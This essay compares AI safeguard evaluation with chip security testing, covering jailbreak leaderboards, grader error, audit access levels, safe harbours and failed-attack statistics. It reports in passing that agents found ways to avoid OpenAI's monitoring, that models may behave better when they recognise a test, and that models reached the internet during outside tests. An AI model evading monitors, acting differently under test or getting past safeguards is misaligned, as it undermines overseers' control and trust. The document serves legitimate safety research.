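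The institute's testers may also know far more than an ordinary attacker. In 2025, according to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI gave them access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, to models without guardrails and to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers. An outsider might need weeks to do what testers with such help can do in seven hours, although the talk does not specify what help the testers had with these two models.

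### Whose claim is on trial?

Moro's team tested chips to try to refute a published guarantee, but few tests of AI services have had that aim. Anthropic's trials came closest, because the company named the safeguard and defined in advance what would count as defeating it. It also chose the questions, rules and dates, as Raspberry Pi did for its chip.

The UK institute examines particular safeguards with their developers' help, so it is well placed to check specific claims. However, its published times do not test any company's promise, because nobody had claimed that a model would withstand attack for eight hours.

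FAR.AI tested services against its own standard, and GAO tested something customers might take for granted, that a chatbot will not help to plan an attack. Poor results in either test can embarrass a company without contradicting anything it has written. The rankings by Artificial Analysis, Gray Swan, Cisco and F5 are even less like tests of a company's claims. They help buyers choose between products, but the top-ranked product may be inadequate and the lowest-ranked may be good enough for harmless work. None of these testers re-ran OpenAI's own jailbreak tests to check the refusal rate it reported for Astra.

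AI developers make few testable promises about their safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective or how it compares with others. Developers can therefore describe their safeguards in whatever terms they like, and outside testers have to invent their own.

### Why the developers differ

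More capable models are not automatically better protected. In the UK institute's data, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards. Timm and colleagues agree and note that Anthropic and OpenAI had been developing layered defences for a year or more.

FAR.AI's data provide a check on part of this explanation. Before trying any jailbreak, the team sent its harmful requests to each model undisguised and recorded how often the API rejected them before the model could answer. The table shows the average rejection rate across the team's two sets of requests. "Broken" marks the fields in which the team later found at least one universal jailbreak.

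| Field | Claude Fable 5 | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1%, broken | 39%, broken |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0%, broken | 6%, broken |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0%, broken | 0%, broken |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0%, broken | 0%, broken |

In nine of the twenty cases, the API rejected most of the plain requests, and the team found no universal jailbreaks. It found them in eight of the other eleven cases. Google and SpaceXAI can evidently screen requests, since both do so for biology, where their safeguards held. Much of the gap between the companies seems to come from how many subjects they have chosen to screen.

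The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 but none against the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, and in some it did worse.

Filters cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT‑5.6 Sol's safeguards held in three fields where its API rejected almost no requests. Its trained refusals, or a check later in the process, must have protected it there. The rejection rates also come from undisguised requests, and a filter that catches those may miss disguised ones. With only four companies, some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

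FAR.AI did not measure how often screening blocks legitimate requests. An API that rejects every harmful request in five fields probably also rejects some legitimate work by chemists and security engineers, as Anthropic admits for cybersecurity. Google and SpaceXAI may have decided that their customers would not accept such rejections. If so, part of the spread between companies reflects a commercial choice rather than a lack of skill.

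Developers of open-weight models have less choice, because anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the filters. Davies reports that the institute found these models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also reports that open models did worst. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that even low-skill attackers almost always got past the safeguards of DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro, a Chinese open model.

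A direct test of the explanation would repeat FAR.AI's attacks on the same model with its filters on and off, much as Raspberry Pi switched off its chip's randomisation. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed service. The UK institute could have done it in 2025, when OpenAI gave it temporary access to both the safeguards and models without them, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

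## What the tester may know, hold and try

Testers can often do several things with a chip that they can't do with a commercial AI service, such as switching off one layer of a defence. The table compares a tester who buys a chip with one who opens an account with an AI service.

| | Chip on a bench | AI service from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | The tester owns it | The provider can close the account |
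| Design | Data sheet, sometimes source code | Little information about filters or monitoring |
| Starting again | Restart the chip | Open a new conversation, but the account keeps its history |
| Number of tries | Depends on time and spare chips | Depends on budget and the provider's rate limits |
| Privacy | The maker sees nothing | The provider can see every attempt |
| Testing one layer | Often possible | Impossible without the provider's help |

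The chip column describes a good case for the tester. Makers of high-security chips often release full documentation only under a confidentiality agreement, and Abdellatif and Hériveaux had only a short data sheet for the DS28C36. But after they bought the chips, Analog Devices could not monitor their work or take the chips back. An open-weight AI model gives a tester the same freedom, but it lacks the filters and account checks of a commercial service.

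A new conversation resets an AI model much as a restart resets a chip, but the safeguards around the model may still respond to what the user did earlier. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a tester's earlier attempts may strengthen the defence against later ones.

Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time. FAR.AI's first round of screening took 1,500 × 8 × 5 = 60,000 requests per model. At 60 requests a minute that takes about 17 hours, and at one a minute almost six weeks. FAR.AI completed its tests, so rate limits don't rule out large studies, but they let the provider decide how long those studies take.

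A provider that sees an attack can also block it before the tester has measured how well it works, which protects the public but leaves the measurement incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, recommends test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, which runs on specially protected hardware, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

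### When an account ban counts as a defence

Account bans stop attackers as well as researchers, so a developer can fairly count them among its safeguards. But they stop honest researchers much sooner. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets past the filters, and that the provider closes an account after 20 failures. A researcher who obeys the rules has one account. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

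1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02.

The researcher therefore has a 98 per cent chance of finding nothing. An attacker who ignores the rules needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and so about 50 accounts. If each new account costs $20, the jailbreak costs about $1,000.

The ban in this example makes the attack harder, but how much harder depends on how difficult it is to open another account, and a researcher who stops at the first ban has not tested that. A developer that wants its bans counted as part of the defence could let approved testers open as many accounts as an attacker plausibly could. It could also exempt testers from bans so that they can measure the filters alone, and estimate separately how much harder the bans make an attack. If the developer's claim concerns only the filter, bans should not affect the result.

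### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret filters

Secrecy can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key.

The main argument for the principle is that keys are easy to replace and designs are not. Many people have to know a product's design to build and maintain it, and a company can't take the knowledge back after a leak. Attackers can also work out a design for themselves, as they did with the RP2350's bought-in memory and with the DS28C36. Secrecy delayed the attacks on both chips but did not prevent them. A published design, such as Raspberry Pi's decryption code, also lets outsiders find mistakes that its makers missed.

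AI developers still have a serious case for keeping the details of their filters secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is especially strong for classifiers. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key because an attacker would still face an enormous number of possible keys, but a classifier has no separate key to keep secret. Anyone with a complete copy could try millions of disguised requests on a private computer and send the service only one that worked. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the service, where the provider may notice and close the account. Publishing the classifier would therefore also weaken monitoring and account bans.

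The numbers inside the classifier make a poor key, although a developer might argue that they serve as one because retraining replaces them. Each refusal gives an attacker a hint about where the classifier draws the line, whereas a wrong guess at a good cryptographic key reveals almost nothing about the right one. Nasr's team used a more detailed form of this feedback in its search attack.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a defence still work if its design becomes known, not that the developer publish the design. Testers can check this under a confidentiality agreement by attacking the safeguard with and without knowledge of the design, as Nasr's team did with MELON. An outsider who never saw the design cannot tell whether the filter or the secrecy stopped an attack. The more that knowing the design helps the attacker, the more the developer is relying on secrecy and the more harm a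 leak would do. Secrecy can be a legitimate temporary defence, provided the developer says it is relying on it and has a replacement ready.

### Permission to test

Chip owners experiment on their own property, but an AI service runs on someone else's computers, and its terms of use commonly forbid users from bypassing its protective measures.

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But the policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It was also written to cover research into security flaws, and persuading a chatbot to explain something dangerous may not count as finding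 one.

US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, including software. The Library of Congress can exempt certain uses for three years at a time. Its exemption for good-faith security research helps people who test devices they have lawfully acquired. In October 2024 the Library declined to add an exemption for research on generative AI, mainly because it concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law. It is unclear whether a jailbreak written in ordinary language violates the prohibition.

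Losing an account is a more immediate worry for many researchers than a lawsuit. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that they may also fear hurting their chances of being hired there. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accused AI companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who expose flaws.

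Their remedy is a safe harbour, a company's public promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not take legal action over it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two such promises. The legal one limits researchers' liability, and the technical one protects them from penalties such as account bans. In return, researchers must protect privacy and avoid causing harm. Legal protection alone would not help the researcher in the example above, whose account closes after 20 attempts.

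In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The reporting platform HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing the following January. Customers can adopt it alongside HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary software, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. The older one is widely used, but I found no count of AI developers that have adopted the new one. Anthropic's programme on the same platform invites jailbreaks of only one model, and only for cyberattacks.

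We found no US law that gives AI testers a safe harbour. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the research-policy group Disclose.io, examined a related group, people who use AI to look for flaws in other systems, and found that none of the ten bills protected them.

An unconditional safe harbour would also be risky, because someone who wanted dangerous information could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to depend on following established good practice.

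### Four levels of access

A safe harbour lets outsiders keep trying, but they need an agreement with the developer to see a filter's design or switch the filter off. Brundage and colleagues sort such agreements into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see or do | What may still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
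| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model, read its reasoning, switch safety classifiers on and off | Differences between documents and practice, or anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | See some of the internals, remove and examine all safeguards, interview staff, read incident records | Problems outside the sampled areas, or sustained concealment |
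| AAL-3, high | Several years | See all models in full, examine any system or decision, monitor changes continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Check tamper-evident records and hardware, make unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Even AAL-1 would let an auditor repeat FAR.AI's attacks with the classifiers on and off. At AAL-2 the auditor can remove each safeguard one at a time and check that the model under test is the one customers use. The higher levels mainly protect against a dishonest company, such as one that might be hiding a model altogether. A tester can learn a good deal about an individual filter without them.

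Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost more than Ledger's $250,000 bench, which Ledger can reuse on the next chip.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 possible by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models. They know from experience what access is useful, but their organisations would also gain from more demand for audits.

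Some testers already work with layers removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology tested models with and without safeguards. The UK institute has also tested OpenAI models with the cyber classifiers off. Both sets of tests were meant to measure what the models could do. To measure the classifiers, testers would have to try to get past them and compare the results.

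Removing safeguards can be dangerous. OpenAI included the UK institute's work in a list of incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside tests. The institute had allowed internet access to make the conditions realistic. Switching off a chip's glitch detector doesn't create a similar danger, because the chip stays on the bench.

Testers who get access under an agreement are also restricted in what they can publish. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI's outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered them payment that did not depend on the result. Moro's team, by contrast, did not need anyone's approval to report that a defence had failed.

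### Auditors by 31 December

In the United States, outside audits are now part of a political agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

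The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place a month later. The commitments are voluntary. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

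Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. An auditor could do this by attacking the controls or by reading the company's own test reports. No published term found so far guarantees a right to attack them. An auditor who only reads reports would be like someone who checks a chip defence only by reading its proof.

The best available evidence comes from pilot projects in which four outside organisations are to work inside OpenAI. The company announced the pilots in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the accord.

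Some of these assessors will do more than read documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can design its own experiments to provoke misbehaviour in models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's own AI agents. In an earlier test, METR found several ways an agent could avoid that monitoring. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.

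Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will mostly review OpenAI's alignment tests but can also run some of its own. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. The announced plans focus on models that OpenAI is training or using internally. None includes an attack on the filters that stop the public from misusing ChatGPT, so the plans would not repeat FAR.AI's or GAO's tests with better access.

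In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for confidential material to be cut from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

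In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also warn that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

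The agreements at least let assessors disclose these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain them publicly essential to the arrangement. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

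Anthropic has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its results. It has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether any of them may attack the classifiers. No comparable terms from the other four companies have been found.

### What chip laboratories add

Chip makers have worked with licensed laboratories for decades, most often under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. For smartcards, the maker typically chooses a laboratory and gives it samples and confidential design documents. The laboratory has to attack the product as well as study the documents. It may also receive special samples with some protections disabled, so it can test the others. A certification body, often a government agency, then reviews the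 laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

The chip's maker pays the laboratory that tests it, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient, since a disappointed maker can take its next chip elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues would forbid such payment at AAL-3 and above, which would rule out the usual arrangement for certifying the chips in passports and bank cards. Transluce is more independent in this respect than a typical smartcard laboratory, because it is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI does provide the computing power and the workspace.

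In other ways the chip laboratory is in a stronger position. Its oversight body can withdraw its licence for poor work, so the laboratory has a reason to resist a customer who wants an easy pass. Many banks and governments will not buy a chip without a certificate, so the maker has to give the laboratory the access it needs. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests and still sell its product. Both systems keep much from the public. A smartcard laboratory's full report is confidential, and outsiders usually see only the certificate and a short summary.

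AI auditors have no equivalent licensing body. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them under the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from a licensing rule, but the gap she points to is real. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the US board that supervises company auditors. Government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

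## What counts as a break, and what a failed attack shows

Testers must decide whether the defence held, whatever access they have. Raspberry Pi could settle this by comparing an entrant's answer with the secret on the board. In AI testing, the attacker usually gets some text, and several steps separate that text from any harm.

### From an answer to harm

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a chemical weapon and the model answers. The answer may contain only textbook information. If it goes further, it may still be too vague to follow, or specific but wrong. Even if it is right, an attacker might have found the same thing with a search engine. An attacker who does learn something new may still lack the materials or skill to use it.

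Most tests stop early in this sequence. The automatic grader that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard scored each answer on how far it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three criteria. The people who checked the grader ignored tone, so they counted an apology followed by usable instructions as a jailbreak, but not an eager opening followed by nothing useful. The team did not assess whether the instructions were correct or would help an attacker.

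Correctness matters because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found that some jailbreaks made models up to 91 per cent less useful, and that more capable models lost no less than others. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lose less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 per cent of its score on average, and the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7 per cent when it could reason at length.

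The newer result is probably the better guide to current models, but it comes from Anthropic staff testing only Anthropic's models. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than a real project. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent. A jailbroken model may therefore answer questions almost as well as before and still be poor at long tasks.

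What the attacker gains also depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects the flaw. To measure the gain directly, researchers could give people a safe substitute for the harmful task and compare those who have the jailbroken model with those who don't. No such trial of the services that FAR.AI and GAO tested has turned up.

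Chip testers also stop short of causing harm. Abdellatif and Hériveaux read locked data from the DS28C36 but could not open the wallet that contained the chip. The result was still clearly a break because the chip's maker had promised to protect the data. An AI developer could likewise promise only that its service will not give certain answers, and testers could check that promise without proving that anyone would be hurt.

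### When the grader is wrong

A large test produces far too many answers for people to read, so most testers use a language model as the grader. It makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real successes, and it flags some answers that are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the two combine:

measured rate = (share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of other answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

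In their example, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the grader classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each system correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. On the first, the grader recognises 76 per cent of the real successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer.

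The formula also affects how to read FAR.AI's results. Its grader missed 24 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other answers. If those rates applied to every attack, one that truly worked on 75 per cent of the requests would have scored only about 58 per cent. To reach FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold, an attack would have had to work on about 98 per cent of the requests.

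The people labelling answers make mistakes too. Timm's team rechecked the 84 answers on which a person and the grader had disagreed, without showing the reviewers either verdict. The reviewers changed 18 of the human labels.

Two success rates may also count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The older method got one answer to each request. The new one got 392, and in effect it succeeded if any of them was harmful. Even if each answer has only a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

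1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A test can also include requests that aren't harmful, and a model that answers one of these has not failed. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

### Counting harmless requests

Testers also need to count the harmless requests that a defence blocks. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one.

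Chip makers notice this kind of error quickly, because a glitch detector that went off in normal use would keep resetting the customer's product. An AI developer can more easily leave it out of a safety report. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block "a large fraction" of low-risk cybersecurity requests and that it widened the safety margin for Claude Fable 5, but it does not report a rate.

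### How chip certification prices an attack

When an attack works, laboratories that certify smartcards also score how much it demanded of the attacker. European certification bodies agreed on the method in shared guidelines, and the latest edition found is the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapted it for the EU's certification scheme in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, rates attacks by the same method.

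Evaluators give each attack two scores and add them together. The identification score measures the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. The exploitation score measures the work of repeating it on another card, assuming that a different attacker does this with a full set of instructions.

The table gives the range of points for each factor and an invented example. In the example, an expert spends three weeks finding a laser attack on a card, using some documents that the maker releases only under a confidentiality agreement. A less skilled person can then repeat the attack in half a day. The points come from the February 2025 text, but ENISA lists a final version from December 2025 as the one that now applies.

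| Factor | Range, finding | Range, repeating | Example, finding | Example, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6 | 0–10 | Three weeks: 3 | Half a day: 3 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0–9 | 0–5 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Number of cards | 0–3 | 0–6 | Five: 0 | One: 0 |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 | Laser bench: 3 | Laser bench: 4 |
| Special test samples | 0–9 | Not allowed | None: 0 | None |
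| Total | | | 13 | 9 |

The attack scores 13 + 9 = 22. The bands are:

- 0 to 15 points: no rating
- 16 to 20: Basic
- 21 to 24: Enhanced-Basic
- 25 to 30: Moderate
- 31 or more: High

A card that has to resist attackers with high attack potential would fail, because this attack needs fewer than 31 points.

Evaluators score an attack twice if they found it with special help, such as samples on which they can run their own test programs. The first score rates the attack as they carried it out, with extra points for the difficulty of getting such samples. The second rates it as an outsider would have to carry it out. They normally use the lower total. The maker can challenge the score, but the certification body makes the final decision.

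The points still depend partly on judgement. Evaluators must estimate how long a real attacker would take and decide what counts as an expert. The scheme is useful because they make these judgements under the same headings for every product, so others can see where they disagree.

### What the AI measures leave out

AI testers commonly use three measures, each covering only part of what a smartcard score covers. One of them, the success rate, doesn't measure effort. Two attacks can each succeed 10 per cent of the time even though one took a specialist months to develop and the other is a sentence from an internet forum.

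The UK AI Security Institute measures the time needed to find a jailbreak in expert hours. This measure leaves out what the experts knew, what tools they had already built and how easily someone else could use the result. Reuse is central to a universal jailbreak, which Davies describes as a recipe for getting harmful information consistently. The smartcard scheme has a rule for a similar case. If an attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack earns no points, because the instructions already contain the key.

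Under the smartcard scheme, finding a jailbreak scores 1 point for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment if an expert does it in seven hours on an ordinary computer. If anyone can then paste it into the service, repeating it adds only 2 points, for the computer, which makes the total 9. Another 6 points for closely guarded design information would bring it to 15, still in the lowest band. The scheme was made for cards and does not account for the chance that a developer might block the jailbreak the next day, so this score is not a formal finding that the service failed. But it suggests that a smartcard evaluator would consider a defence weak if an expert could break it in seven hours.

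FAR.AI's dollar prices are easy to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that they reflect how hard an attack is to find rather than what anyone would pay for it. They leave out the cost of building the toolkit and the experienced tester's wages.

Anthropic's draft severity scale comes closest to the smartcard scheme, because it scores how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak separately from the effort of turning it into a working attack. It also scores how much the attacker gains and how many different tasks the jailbreak works on. The total of the four scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels, each meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it.

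Unlike attack potential, this scale combines the attacker's effort with the harm. That helps a company decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but the combined score doesn't show how hard the safeguard was to break. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so its severity can rise when somebody publishes it. Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks that researchers submit, whereas a smartcard maker has to accept the certification body's decision.

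### Three thousand failed attacks

All these measures describe attacks that worked. If none did, testers can still put a limit on how often attacks get through, provided the attempts were random and independent. FAR.AI used this reasoning for the two models it could not break. In general, if n attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. For 3,000 attempts, the limit is

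3 / 3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

That may sound reassuring, but a popular service can receive thousands of hostile requests. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent tries is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

The attackers could expect about ten successes. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but 3,000 attempts are too few to show that. Testers would need about three million attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

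Grader errors weaken the result further. If the grader misses one real success in four, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n, and testers need 4,000 attempts instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Reusing the same disguises can weaken the result much more. For example, the 3,000 attempts might consist of 30 disguises, each applied to 100 requests. If a disguise tends to work on nearly all requests or on none, the test gives little more evidence than 30 independent attempts, and the limit is about 10 per cent. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

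The calculation fails altogether against an attacker who learns from each try. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, and only one opens it. Testers who try 3,000 random combinations will almost certainly fail, and they can correctly report that fewer than 0.1 per cent of combinations work. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, a burglar who listens can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 6 × 10 = 60 tries.

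The limit was correct for random guessing, but the burglar did not guess at random. Nasr's search attack used similar hints from AI systems, and Spensky's automatic search found reliable settings on a chip where most glitches had failed. Random attempts, however many, cannot replace a tester who studies the defence and tries to beat it.

### One success against many failures

A single successful attack can refute the claim that a defence is sufficient, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no observation can refute a claim that a defence is *necessary*. For example, to disprove the claim that no AI service is secure without an output filter, someone would have to produce a secure service that has no filter. But nobody can observe that a service is secure, because a future attack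 may still succeed.

Each new attack is therefore a reason to add a defence, but nothing that happens afterwards is a reason to remove one. Herley's main example is password advice. Using a different random password for every account protects the other accounts if one password leaks. But a person with 100 accounts who did this with reasonably strong passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. AI developers face a similar risk if they add a filter after every new jailbreak and never test whether the older filters are still useful. Each filter may go on blocking harmless requests.

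A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objects that security is a matter of degree, so it makes little sense to ask whether something is secure or not. Herley anticipates this objection in his paper. If people who follow a piece of security advice suffer as many attacks as people who ignore it, a defender of the advice can still say that it is only a backup, that attackers have not yet tried the method it blocks, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the sample. No result can therefore disprove the claim that the advice "improves" security.

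The objection is stronger when the degrees are measured on a scale. If a maker claims that every attack on its card needs at least 31 points, an attack that needs 22 refutes the claim. Herley's own, similar remedy is to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. For example, a developer could predict that a fixed set of attacks will succeed at least twice as often with a certain filter switched off. If the success rate hardly changes, that is evidence against the filter.

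No published rebuttal of Herley's paper has turned up, but the standard it applies is not settled. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

The logical point can also make failed attacks seem less useful than they are. They cannot prove that a defence works, but they can make it more likely. How much more depends on whether the testers would have found a weakness if there had been one. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a filter has a serious hole and that it has none. If the testers would find such a hole 80 per cent of the time and they find nothing, the chance of a hole falls from 50 per cent to

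(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the testers would find a weakness only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that one exists falls only to about 47 per cent when they fail, so the engineer has learned almost nothing from the test. This is why the lack of a winner in Raspberry Pi's second challenge is so hard to interpret. A developer could estimate its testers' ability by first giving them a version with a known weakness and seeing how many of them find it.

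### Safety cases and the risk of theatre

No single test can show whether a system is safe, so some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that a lone attacker cannot use it to make a biological weapon. The supporting claims might be that the filters stop most attempts, that monitoring catches a persistent attacker within days, and that a jailbroken model is too unreliable to help much.

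Attacks on the filter are evidence for the first of these claims, and the others need their own. Timm and colleagues write that a full safety case also requires detailed modelling of the risk. This structure lets a reader see what depends on a new finding. For example, Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. A developer whose argument relied on that assumption would have to strengthen the filters or the monitoring, or give up the conclusion.

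A safety case can still be wrong in the way Moro's proof was, because every step can follow correctly from an assumption that does not fit the real system. The developer who writes the case also wants to release the product, and so has a reason to look only for supporting evidence. Attacks by outsiders are a useful check because outsiders don't have to accept the developer's assumptions.

Those attacks can in turn become theatre. AI developers use the term red-teaming for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A company can hire a red team, give it two weeks and a narrow task, and announce that experts have tested the product. If the company would have released the product whatever the team found, the exercise reassured the public without protecting anyone. Even honest organisers can produce theatre without meaning to, as Raspberry Pi would have if it had kept to its first deadline.

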